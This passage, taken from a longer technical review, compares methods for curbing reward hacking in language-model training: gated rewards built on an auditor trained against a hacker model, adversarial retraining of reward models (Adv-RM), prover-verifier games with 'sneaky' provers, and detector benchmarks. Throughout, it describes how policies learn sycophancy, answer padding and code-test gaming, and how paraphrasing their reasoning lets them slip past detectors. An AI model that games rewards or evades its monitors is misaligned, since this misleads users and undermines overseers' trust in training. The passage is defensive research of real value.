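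The result is also encouraging for detecting exploits that lie along the preference direction, which the filter tends to miss. If the auditor can still detect them in the reversed test, it has learned something it couldn't have learned directly from the filter.

The test is fairly mild, though. If every exploit had agreed with the direction better than every genuine response, a probe that relied on agreement would have had an AUC near zero. An AUC of 0.43 means that the direction was close to useless in this test, but not strongly misleading. An auditor that relied partly on the direction would lose only that part of its judgement, which would fit the small drop from its usual average of 0.82. A stronger reversal would show how much the auditor relies on the direction. If the exploits came from the hacker and the genuine responses from the dataset, an auditor that recognised authors would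 also have passed.

### Exploits that the hacker didn't find

The auditor can learn only from what the hacker finds, and reinforcement learning tends to narrow the hacker's search. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes this tendency in models trained to attack other models' safety rules, and evaluates its defence on attacks withheld from training.

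Beigi and colleagues tested each auditor on exploits from the other two tasks. The table gives the AUCs.

| Exploits in the test | Sycophancy auditor | Length auditor | Code auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Padded answers | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Gamed code | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.84 |

Detection transfers well between sycophancy and length bias, but an auditor trained on either detects code gaming little better than chance. The auditor trained on code gaming does only slightly better on the other two. Beigi and colleagues conclude that auditors need separate training data for code gaming, which seems right.

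They explain the pattern with a two-dimensional plot of the reward model's activations for exploits. Sycophantic and padded answers occupy nearly the same region, while gamed code forms a separate cluster nearby. They take this to mean that sycophancy and padding exploit similar features in the reward model. But the plot includes only exploits, and code would probably form a separate cluster even if none of it were gamed. Adding the genuine responses would show how much of the separation comes from the subject matter.

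An auditor that only recognises its own hacker's style could show the same pattern of transfer. The hackers for sycophancy and length bias start from the same kind of model and both write ordinary prose, so an auditor that learned one hacker's style could also recognise the other's. Knowing that style would help less in recognising a hacker's program. Good transfer between the two prose tasks therefore doesn't prove that the auditor has a general concept of an undeserved reward.

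Beigi and colleagues also trained policies with auditors from other tasks. Their first version gives the following results for Llama-2-7B, shown next to its plain KL baseline.

| Policy training | Sycophancy | Length in tokens | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 58.3% | 268 | 48.5% |
| Gate with sycophancy auditor | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Gate with length auditor | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
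| Gate with code auditor | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| Gate with auditor for all three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

Auditors borrowed between sycophancy and length bias did far better than the KL penalty. On code, Beigi and colleagues call the benefit of a borrowed auditor weaker but still meaningful, because gaming fell from 61.3% with plain PPO to 48.2% or 51.6%. The KL penalty, which uses no information about exploits, reduced gaming to 48.5%. Beigi and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it suggests that the borrowed auditors may have reduced gaming on code only by weakening the training signal in general.

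A gate can reduce test gaming without detecting it, because smaller rewards make the KL penalty relatively stronger, which keeps the policy closer to a starting model that rarely games the tests. An AUC of 0.55 or 0.58 is close to chance, so other explanations are unlikely. The comparison with the KL baseline can't prove this, because the baseline uses only one penalty strength.

A developer could test for general damping by shuffling the auditor's probabilities among the responses in each batch. The gate would then reduce rewards by the same average factor, but without any information about which responses were exploits. If gaming fell to about 50% again, the borrowed auditors' ability to recognise exploits had not contributed to the drop. The same test would be useful for the code auditor on the prose tasks. Its results of 54.8% and 246 tokens are slightly better than the KL baseline's,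 so it may detect some exploits there.

An auditor trained on all three exploits was almost as good as each specialised auditor. A developer who knows several exploits in advance can therefore train one auditor to cover them all with little loss in performance, but this doesn't help with an exploit nobody has listed.

Hacking seems to spread between tasks more readily than detection does. In the first version, a hacker trained only on code raised its rate of sycophantic answers from 36.2% to 58.7%, although its training never rewarded sycophancy. A hacker trained on sycophancy gamed 28.3% of code problems, compared with 4.2% for the starting model. So a developer who trained a hacker and auditor only on code could end up with a policy that flatters users more, and the auditor would be poor at detecting the flattery.

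It isn't clear that the hacker learned a general tendency to exploit rewards. Reinforcement learning on code might have weakened the starting model's other habits, including its willingness to disagree with users. Training another copy of the starting model on the same problems, but with hidden tests it can't game, would distinguish the two explanations. If that copy's sycophancy rose as much as the hacker's, learning to cheat on code wasn't the cause.

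### Evidence from other detectors

An independent comparison shows that a high score on familiar data can be misleading. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined relevant parts of eleven public reward-hacking datasets into a benchmark of 92,761 rows. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, to answer yes or no when asked whether a response was a hack. They trained one version on free-form responses and another on multiple-choice questions, which include the benchmark's sycophancy examples.

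| Detector | AUC on free-form responses | AUC on multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.783 | 0.587 |
| Fine-tuned on free-form responses | 0.997 | 0.445 |
| Fine-tuned on multiple choice | 0.492 | 0.999 |

Both versions were almost perfect on new examples of the format they had trained on and worse than guessing on the other. Fine-tuning on multiple choice destroyed a moderate ability the model had before. Quan and colleagues warn that when training and test data are a random split of one source, a detector can rely on that source's task templates, formatting and labelling procedures. Such cues may well raise the auditor's AUCs on its own tasks.

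Quan and colleagues got better results when the test data had the same format as the training data but came from a different source. They repeated the training six times, each time leaving out one source of free-form responses and testing on it. The average AUC rose from 0.859 before fine-tuning to 0.895. On a collection of code problems and literary questions it rose from 0.745 to 0.984, so a detector can learn something that carries over to a new source. But on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of short tasks that state an exploitable measure of success, it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. The developer of an auditor wouldn't know in advance which of these cases a new exploit would resemble.

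The detector's probabilities got worse even though its ranking improved. Its average cross-entropy loss on withheld sources rose from 0.550 to 1.373, which is worse than the 0.693 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. A few very confident errors probably account for most of the rise. In a gated reward, errors like these can remove almost all of a good answer's reward or leave an exploit with nearly all of its reward. Evaluating an auditor therefore requires checking its probabilities on unfamiliar exploits as well as its AUC.

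Small detectors can also rely on signs that are easy to remove. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a 14-million-parameter model that matched a leading language model's AUC at detecting hacks by AI agents. It relied mostly on what the agents wrote in their reasoning. When trained only on their actions, it had an AUC of 0.76. Paraphrasing the reasoning let 23% of hacks escape detection. If such a detector gated a reward, the policy would gain by describing its hacks differently, and it could keep hacking.

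Work on lie detection suggests another possible cause of poor transfer. Earlier lie detectors often failed on new kinds of lie. One hypothesis, discussed in a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, is that they had learned the wrong features from lies the monitored model hadn't produced itself. The stage 2 auditor also judges a different model (the policy) from the one that supplied its exploits (the hacker), but the mismatch should be smaller because the two begin as identical copies.

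Two kinds of exploit may have something in common even when an auditor trained on one transfers poorly to the other. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* studied probes that detect deception from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Limiting a probe to a few principal components of its training activations let it transfer to three new datasets almost as well as a probe trained on those datasets. The training activations already contained the useful signal, mixed with features that worked only on the training data. The same may be true of code gaming and sycophancy, so limiting the auditor's inputs in this way is worth trying. The developer would still have to choose the right components without labelled examples of the new exploit.

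### Figures that don't fit together

Some of the auditor's reported figures are hard to reconcile. For sycophancy, Beigi and colleagues report error rates of 6.8% on one class and 8.6% on the other. If we draw one genuine response and one exploit at random, the auditor classifies both correctly with probability $(1 - 0.068)(1 - 0.086) \approx 0.85$. When it does, it must also rank the genuine response above the exploit. The AUC is therefore at least 0.85, but they report 0.82.

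This is only a lower bound, because the auditor will also rank some of the remaining pairs correctly. If it guessed on pairs it put in the same class, the AUC would be about 0.92. The same calculation gives at least 0.89 for both length bias and code gaming, but the reported AUCs are 0.79 and 0.84. Beigi and colleagues don't make this calculation. Unless one set of figures contains a mistake, the error rates and the AUCs must come from different test sets, with the error rates measured on the easier one.

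Error rates below 10% suggest to a developer that the gate will rarely penalise a good answer, but an AUC of 0.79 means the auditor wrongly orders about one in five pairs of an exploit and a good answer. The weaker results are the safer guide until it is clear which test set is closer to what a policy writes during training.

The paper's revised version credits much of the auditor's accuracy to the filter, but the first version, which describes no such filter, already reports AUCs of 0.82, 0.79 and 0.84 for the three exploits. The first version's replay buffer admitted only high-scoring responses that fooled the auditor, but other exploit examples came straight from the current hacker. By the revised version's account, an auditor trained this way should have done considerably worse.

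The base model may differ between these experiments, which could explain part of the discrepancy. The original system might also have used a filter that the first version did not mention, or the revision might have kept some of the old figures. Neither version settles the matter, and the discrepancy makes the comparison between selection methods less reliable as evidence that the filter is necessary.

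The first version also overstates a result on the hacker, claiming that training on all three tasks produced more hacking than training on any single one. Its figures support this only for length bias, where the rate was 78.1% after combined training and 52.3% after single-task training. Combined training produced less sycophancy (68.9% compared with 72.4%) and less code gaming (59.7% compared with 61.3%). The finding that hacking spreads from one task to another doesn't depend on this claim.

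### A gated reward is still a reward

Even if the auditor has learned none of these shortcuts, the policy may still find exploits, because it will maximise a new reward, the proxy reward multiplied by the auditor's probability. This reward is wrong wherever the reward model and the auditor are both wrong. The gate may make exploits harder to find, but if the highest-scoring response under the new reward is still an exploit, enough training will lead the policy to it.

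The objection is especially strong here because the auditor adds no new human judgements. Its genuine examples come from the preference data, and its exploit labels come from comparing the hacker's outputs with that same data inside the reward model. The auditor can use more of this information than a single score does, which may explain its success so far. But if annotators never considered some flaw, neither the reward model nor the exploit score can directly identify it as a flaw. The policy can try as many responses as the developer has compute for, and it receives a score for each.

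Beigi and colleagues reply with the same argument they gave for freezing the auditor, that the hacker put more pressure on the auditor than the policy will. This is reasonable for a training run of ordinary length, since a gate can be useful even if it could not withstand unlimited training.

But the policy's pressure isn't always milder. The table shows how much each model gains, before any KL penalty, by raising the auditor's probability for a response with a proxy reward of 0.9.

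| Change in the auditor's probability | Hacker's gain | Policy's gain, exponent of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.21 to 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| From 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

While the auditor is catching a response, the hacker gains more than the policy does from a small increase in the probability. Above about 0.53, the policy gains more. The hacker therefore practises mainly on raising low probabilities, while the policy has more reason to refine responses that the auditor already half accepts.

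The policy also has a weaker KL penalty than the hacker (0.05 against 0.1), so training can move it further towards an undetected exploit. For a reward $R$ and a penalty $\beta$, training to the optimum would multiply the starting probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$. Suppose an undetected exploit has a reward 0.2 points higher than an honest answer that was equally likely at the start. At the optimum, the exploit would be about 7 times as likely as the honest answer with the hacker's penalty, and about 55 times as likely with the policy's. Real runs stop well before the optimum, and the policy's lower learning rate slows its approach, but a longer run would get closer.

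Beigi and colleagues' claim would be fairly easy to test. A developer could freeze the finished auditor and train a fresh hacker against it, using the policy's KL penalty and a different random seed. The developer would need independent checks, such as hidden tests, to identify which of the hacker's responses were exploits. The number of training steps before verified exploits began to pass the gate would give a rough idea of how long a policy run could safely last.

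## Adv-RM: retraining the reward model on the exploits found

A gated reward leaves the reward model's mistakes in place and relies on the auditor to catch them. A developer can instead correct the reward model by retraining it with exploits added to its training data. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech took this approach in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025). Their system, Adv-RM, also trains a hacker by reinforcement learning, but it detects exploits by comparing the scores of two reward models instead of using an auditor.

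### Paying the hacker for disagreement

The hacker attacks one reward model, the target, while another serves as a comparison. Both scores are on a scale with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Rewarding the hacker for any large gap between the scores would be the obvious choice, but two models can both like a good response and differ only about how good it is. Bukharin and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the comparison model's score:

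$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$R_1$ is the target's score, $R_2$ is the comparison model's score, and $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives the starting model's responses to the same prompt. The constant $C$ should be large enough that the hacker gets a lower reward for a response below that average than for any response above it. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$.

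Suppose $\lambda$ is 10, $C$ is 25 and the starting model averages 0.2. A response that scores 1.0 with the target and 0.5 with the comparison model earns the hacker −4. If the comparison model gives it −2 instead, the hacker earns 21. A response that scores only 0.1 with the target earns −24.9, whatever the comparison model makes of it. (The paper's appendix lists $C$ as −25, which would turn the penalty into a bonus, so the sign is probably a slip.)

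The method needs both the threshold and the unequal weights. In a test where the full method succeeded on 93% of prompts, weighting the two models equally cut the success rate to 16%, and removing the threshold cut it to zero. Without a threshold, the hacker can earn a high reward by writing text that both models score low, which isn't an exploit.

### From attacks to training pairs

A filter then selects the successful attacks from everything the hacker wrote during training. A response passes if the target scores it above $T(x)$ and the weighted difference $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ has a z-score above 1.96. The z-score is the number of standard deviations the difference lies above its average for the starting model's responses. If those differences follow a normal distribution, about 2.5% of the starting model's responses have a z-score above 1.96.

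With such a large $\lambda$, the comparison model's score almost entirely determines the weighted difference. If the two models' scores correlate at 0.8 on ordinary responses and $\lambda$ is 10, the weighted difference correlates at −0.998 with the comparison model's score. In effect, the filter keeps responses that the target rates above average and the comparison model rates among the worst few percent.

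Each attack that passes becomes the rejected response in a new preference pair. The preferred response is an ordinary one from the starting model, chosen from those the target scores above average. No annotator reviews the pair. If the target scores the attack 2.0 and the ordinary response 0.5, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the ordinary response only an 18% chance of being preferred, so training on the pair changes the target considerably.

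Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and then trained a new hacker against it. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacks aren't very diverse and the reward model overfits to them.

### Why disagreement can serve as a label

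To check whether disagreement indicates poor quality, Bukharin and colleagues used a synthetic setting in which a gold reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, replaced the human annotators and defined true quality. They trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on its labels, varying only the random seed that set the order of the training data.

Disagreement between the reward models had a correlation of −0.05 with true quality on the starting model's responses, which made it almost useless as a signal there, but −0.70 on the hacker's outputs. This is probably because the training data make it clear how to score ordinary responses, so the small disagreements that remain are mostly noise. The data provide much less guidance on strange text, so two models can give it very different scores. Strange text is also usually bad, so the higher score is more likely to be wrong.

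This is also an argument against the popular defence of subtracting an ensemble's disagreement from the reward during policy training. Most of the policy's outputs are ordinary, and on those the penalty would mainly add noise. Adv-RM uses disagreement only to pick out extreme cases.

The −0.70 correlation is unsurprising, though, because the hacker's reward depends mostly on getting a low score from the comparison model, and that model learned from the same labels that define true quality. Its lowest scores should therefore predict poor responses. The correlation shows that the comparison model was usually right about the hacker's outputs, which is what the label requires, but a comparison model with worse training data would be right less often.

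### How well the attacks work

In the synthetic setting, an attack succeeds under the standard criterion if the target scores it above another response but the attack's true score is lower. It succeeds under the strict criterion if the target scores it above average but its true score is more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The table gives success rates on test prompts.

| Attack | Standard | Strict |
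|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM, best of four attempts | 100% | 100% |
| Replacing words with synonyms (TextFooler) | 18.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary policy trained for too long | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Rewriting in another style (StyleAdv) | 0% | 0% |
| Using a response to a different prompt (RRM) | 0% | 0% |

The overtrained policy is the most relevant comparison, because it is what a developer worries about. It was trained for three times as many steps as gave the best results, yet it often still wrote good answers with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. Adv-RM's hacker therefore finds much worse failures than ordinary training does in a run of that length, which makes it useful for measuring a reward model's weaknesses. This comparison does not show whether repairing those failures also protects against the milder ones that a policy tends to find.

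Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three reward models that were then among the best on the RewardBench leaderboard, and claim success rates of over 80%. The results depend on who judges the responses:

| Target | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

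The human figures roughly support the claim, with a standard error of five or six points for the two Nemotron models. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that some attacks may also fool the language models that judge the responses. This would explain the 24%, especially since the judge and target in that case are both from the Llama family and may share weaknesses.

The exploits were crude and differed from model to model. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. The 70B Nemotron model tolerated gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the 340B model overrated responses without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model didn't work on the other. More recent reward models have similar problems. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that a model ranked first on RewardBench 2 could score gibberish above good answers.

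### Does the policy hack less?

Retraining made policy training more stable. In a setting with real human preference data, policies trained on Adv-RM's reward models kept improving over the starting model for two to three times as many steps as those trained on a conventional reward model. The paper's introduction rounds this up to three times. These runs are fairly short. In the attack experiments, an ordinary policy reached its best performance after about 50 steps in the synthetic setting and 80 in the real one, so even a threefold extension is weak evidence about very long training.

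The best policy reached during training was only slightly better than before. Adv-RM mainly delayed the decline, which helps a developer who can't tell when to stop training. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a standard benchmark would barely have shown the improvement in stability. Two language models and a reward model judged the real-data policies on 128 prompts.

Adv-RM with two rounds took 672 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s, compared with 224 for conventional training of a reward model and a policy. Each round requires a full reinforcement learning run for the hacker (192 GPU-hours) and training a new reward model (32 GPU-hours).

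The lack of successful attacks after two rounds is limited evidence of safety, because it shows only that this hacker, with this comparison model and this amount of training, no longer finds exploits. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found that adversarial training appeared to greatly reduce the success rate of attacks on a search model when the attack budget was small, but the reduction was much smaller with a larger budget.

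### Biases that both models share

Adv-RM can't find an exploit that both reward models overrate, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. The hacker's reward penalizes such exploits. With $\lambda = 10$, an exploit that raises both scores by one point lowers the hacker's reward by nine. If both models learned from the annotators to favor long or agreeable answers, training will steer the hacker away from padding and flattery, so disagreement between the models misses much the same exploits as the preference direction.

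Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no method using only the scores can remove this limit. Ignoring constant offsets for each prompt, they write each evaluator's score as the true quality plus an error, $r_j = q + e_j$. Adding any amount $h$ to a response's quality and subtracting it from every evaluator's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Two reward models that correctly value long answers can therefore produce the same scores as two that both overvalue them, and distinguishing these cases requires outside information.

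Their formulas also show that disagreement becomes less useful as the reward models' errors become more correlated. For two models whose errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the error in their average score has variance $\sigma^2(1+\rho)/2$, and their expected disagreement, measured as the mean squared distance from that average, is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)/2$. With independent errors, both equal half of $\sigma^2$. With a correlation of 0.9, the error variance of the average rises to 95% of $\sigma^2$ and the disagreement falls to 5%. The models therefore disagree least, and so look most reliable, when averaging reduces their error least.

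A comparison model with a different training history should help. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles were more robust when their members were pretrained separately, although policies could still exploit errors that all members shared. The two models in Adv-RM's synthetic setting differed only in the order of their data, which is about the smallest difference possible. For the Skywork model, the comparison model came from another developer and had a different base model. But even unrelated reward models learn from people, who may generally overrate confident, flattering answers. For code, hidden tests could supply the outside information that Afrin and Shihab's argument requires.

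### Gating against retraining

Beigi and colleagues compared the gate with Adv-RM and with a third method, which retrains the reward model on the outputs of their own hacker and uses no auditor. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were these:

| Measure | Adv-RM | Retrained on their hacker's outputs | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness | 72.8 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Length in tokens | 198 | 184 | 157 |
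| Code gaming | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Pass@1 | 37.3% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

Adv-RM and the retrained model both rely on retraining, but their exploits come from different hackers. Switching to Beigi and colleagues' hacker lowered sycophancy by 4.5 points and gaming by 4.1, but slightly reduced helpfulness. Using that same hacker with the gate instead of retraining lowered sycophancy by another 6.7 points and gaming by another 13.9. So the choice between retraining and gating seems to matter more than the source of the exploits, especially for code. The gap between the retrained model and the gate was similar on the other base models, at 6.5 to 7.7 points for sycophancy and 14 to 15 for gaming.

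Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to biases shared by its two reward models. The theory supports this account, but it doesn't explain why Adv-RM still removed about 60% of the increase in sycophancy that plain PPO caused, even though its hacker had an incentive to avoid sycophancy. One possible reason is that the new pairs always favour the starting model's responses over the hacker's, so the reward model may learn a general preference for the starting model's style. That would keep the policy close to the starting model, much as a KL penalty does. Adv-RM's lower helpfulness score compared with plain PPO (72.8 against 79.2) fits this explanation.

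They attribute the gate's lead over retraining to the auditor acting continuously, whereas a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get around. This isn't convincing, because the auditor stays frozen during policy training and a retrained reward model also scores every response as it arrives. In both cases, the policy can search a fixed reward function for weaknesses.

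How each method lowers a score may matter more. A preference pair trains the reward model only to rank an exploit below one particular good answer. Once the good answer leads by a few points, further training on the pair has little effect. The exploit can still outscore the mediocre honest answers that the policy usually writes, so cheating can still earn more reward. A gate that detects the exploit scores it below even poor honest answers.

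The comparison may also understate how well retraining works. Beigi and colleagues describe a single round of it, while Bukharin and colleagues got their best results from two. The hacker Beigi and colleagues used had learned to evade an auditor, so its exploits may be more useful for training an auditor than for retraining a reward model. They also ran every method themselves and may have tuned their own more carefully. The table has no error bars, though a gap of 14 points on all three base models is unlikely to be chance. A fairer test would give retraining a second round with a fresh hacker and the same total compute.

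A retrained reward model does have practical advantages. A developer can use it wherever they would use an ordinary reward model, for instance to pick the best of several responses, and doesn't have to keep the reward positive. A developer can also use both methods, by retraining the reward model first and then training an auditor on the new model's activations.

### Retraining without a hacker

Tamber and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo, avoid the labelling problem by making the bad examples themselves. They study models that score text, including search models as well as reward models, and train them on damaged copies of existing responses. Some copies contain misspellings or swapped words, some contain tokens chosen with the model's own gradients to raise the score, and some contain an unrelated sentence. None of these edits should improve a response, so if the damaged copy $\tilde{y}$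 outscores the original $y$, the model has made a mistake. The extra loss is a squared penalty on any such increase,

$$w\,\max\big(0,\; r(x,\tilde{y}) - r(x,y)\big)^2,$$

where $w$ sets its strength. A copy that gains half a point costs $0.25w$, and one that loses points costs nothing. The combined method also adds small worst-case disturbances to the model's numerical representation of the text.

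This made the reward models harder to fool, but they were still far from robust. The attacks repeatedly edit a rejected response until it outscores the preferred one. The combined training reduced the success rate of simple spelling and word edits from 93% to 63% and nearly tripled the average number of edits required. Replacements suggested by another language model read more naturally, and their success rate fell only from 99% to 97%. Training against one type of attack often gave little protection against another. Larger models weren't reliably safer. Among three sizes of a strong public reward model, the 3-billion-parameter version generally resisted attacks better than the 8-billion-parameter version.

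The policies trained on these reward models were somewhat better. Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct policies with either ordinary or adversarially trained reward models, and Gemini 3 Flash compared their answers on 1,774 prompts. It preferred the policy from the adversarially trained model in about 46% of comparisons and the other policy in 39–43%, and the rest were ties. The difference was statistically significant at both KL penalty strengths tested. The preferred policies also stayed closer to the starting model, so moving further from it to gain reward doesn't explain their advantage.

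The gain is modest, but it required no hacker, comparison model or new annotations. The training used answers damaged in ways that no reasonable policy would produce, which suggests that some of the benefit of adversarial training doesn't depend on finding the exact exploits a policy will use. Sycophancy is harder to address this way, because a flattering answer isn't a damaged copy of an honest one. A developer could deliberately write flattering versions and add them to the training data, but would first have to know that flattery was the problem.

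## Auditors that keep learning: prover-verifier games and a music discriminator

A frozen auditor or a retrained reward model stays fixed during the run, so the policy can keep searching it for mistakes. A developer can instead keep training the classifier as new exploits appear. Two systems do this, but they get their labels differently. The prover-verifier game uses school mathematics problems, whose known answers show which solutions are wrong. Music has no correct answers, so the music system trains its classifier to distinguish the policy's output from human compositions.

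### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

In a prover-verifier game, a strong model (the prover) writes solutions and a weaker one (the verifier) scores how likely they are to be correct. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, played this game at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. They mainly wanted solutions that people could check easily, which they call legibility, but the game also includes an auditor (the verifier) and a hacker (the "sneaky" prover). A single language model is prompted to play either a helpful prover, which should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, or the sneaky prover, which should write incorrect solutions that convince it.

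In each round, the verifier trains first, on a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from the original model and the provers of all earlier rounds. The prover then trains against this verifier with PPO, using a separate half of the problems. For the next round, both models return to their original parameters, and only the verifier's training data change. The prover's reward function therefore stays fixed within a round, but an exploit found in one round becomes training data for the verifier in the next.

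Kirchner and colleagues compared two main rewards for the prover. The simpler one, correctness-gated convincingness (CGC), pays the verifier's score $V$ if the solution suits the role and a constant −2 if it doesn't. The other, signed relative convincingness (SRC), first subtracts the average score of the batch to get $V'$:

$$R_{\mathrm{SRC}} = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it doesn't} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0. \end{cases}$$

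Suppose the sneaky prover writes four solutions, two with a score of 3 and two with a score of −1, so the average is 1. The rewards are then:

| Sneaky prover's solution | Verifier's score | CGC | SRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and convincing | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Right and convincing | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Right and unconvincing | −1 | −2 | −1 |

Under CGC, the sneaky prover always gains by being wrong, even if its solution is unconvincing. Under SRC, an unconvincing solution earns −1 whether it is right or wrong, so the prover has to become convincing before correctness affects its reward.

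SRC worked better than CGC. Under CGC, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed to catch up with the helpful one didn't rise consistently from round to round, so the verifier wasn't steadily becoming harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers quickly developed different styles under CGC, and that the verifier learned to recognise the styles instead of the errors. They tested this by training a very small classifier to guess which prover had written a solution. Under SRC, its AUC came close to 1 in the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last, while under CGC the provers remained easy to tell apart.

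This is a direct measurement of the authorship problem that Beigi and colleagues' auditor may have. The same check on the auditor's training data would probably give an AUC near 1.

### How hard the verifier was to fool

To measure robustness, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against each of the verifiers from successive rounds. They used three rewards for these attacks, including one based only on the verifier's score. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute was vulnerable in round 0, when it had trained only on the original model's natural mistakes. In later rounds, none of the attacks found an exploit within 8,000 training steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

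These results give some support to Beigi and colleagues' claim that an auditor trained against a hacker can withstand policy training. Each verifier was frozen during the attack, and the later ones resisted much longer than the one that had never been trained against an adversary. But the attacks used only provers from the same model family on the same kind of easy problem, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that these attacks are far from complete.

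*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had suggested that a checking agent must be more powerful than the agent it checks. In this game, however, a verifier as large as the prover was a poor choice. It didn't become more robust over the rounds, possibly because a prover similar to the verifier can more easily predict its mistakes. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the data mixture only for the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute, so both failures may partly reflect poor settings.

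### What people could check

Training the prover only for correct answers made its solutions hard to follow. According to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimised ones. The game kept the helpful prover's solutions about as easy to judge as the original model's, but accuracy improved only half as much as it did with training for correctness alone.

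In the main human study, 75 people made 15,983 judgements, with 45 seconds to judge each solution. Kirchner and colleagues also report that people found the sneaky prover's solutions harder to judge in later rounds, which would mean that exploits aimed at a small model also work on humans. That evidence comes from a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

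### What exact answers buy

A program compares each final answer with the known one, so the verifier's labels don't depend on a reward model. A wrong solution that convinces the verifier is certainly an exploit. The helpful prover's solution counts as incorrect if it makes a mistake, and the sneaky prover's counts as correct if it reaches the right answer. The label therefore doesn't depend only on who wrote the solution, whereas it does for Beigi and colleagues' auditor. An unusually good solution also keeps its correct label, even if it barely resembles earlier ones.

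The certainty covers only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning still counts as correct, even though the people in the study had to judge the whole solution. If every training problem has a known answer, a developer can reward correctness without a verifier. A verifier would be most valuable for catching exploits on problems without known answers, but Kirchner and colleagues trained on a single dataset and didn't test this.

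In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) try to avoid the loss of accuracy by first training a solver for correctness alone, then freezing it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work in a form that a small verifier can check. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, even if it is wrong. In its sneaky role, it is given the correct answer and must argue for a different one, so it doesn't need to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid.

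On school mathematics, the solver reached 57.0% accuracy and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the original game. The sneaky translator also needed more training to fool the second verifier than the first. Kim and Lee point out that the original game may have scored low partly because its prover couldn't reason before writing its proof. They ran no tests with people, so it isn't clear that the translations are easier for humans to check.

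*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses a dialogue between two prompted models, without training either to win. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to defend a deliberately wrong answer to a difficult science question, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could question it for up to twelve rounds. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of 198 runs. The rate was 9.1% when the prover was also told that its opponent was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. Reinforcement learning could probably find more persuasive arguments, so these rates are weak evidence of how well such a verifier would perform as a source of reward.

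### A music policy that acts as its own hacker

Kirchner and colleagues also tried their game without the two roles. The prover maximised the verifier's score until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, and the verifier then trained on samples from that run. In later rounds, the prover generally took longer to become this inaccurate. A policy can therefore supply exploits without a separate hacker.

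*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to a task with no exact answers. The policy adds chords to a melody in real time, without access to the notes still to come. Its main reward is a coherence score from models trained to recognise which chords belong with which melodies. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy learns to repeat a few simple chords that fit almost any melody. One musician complained that a system trained this way "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

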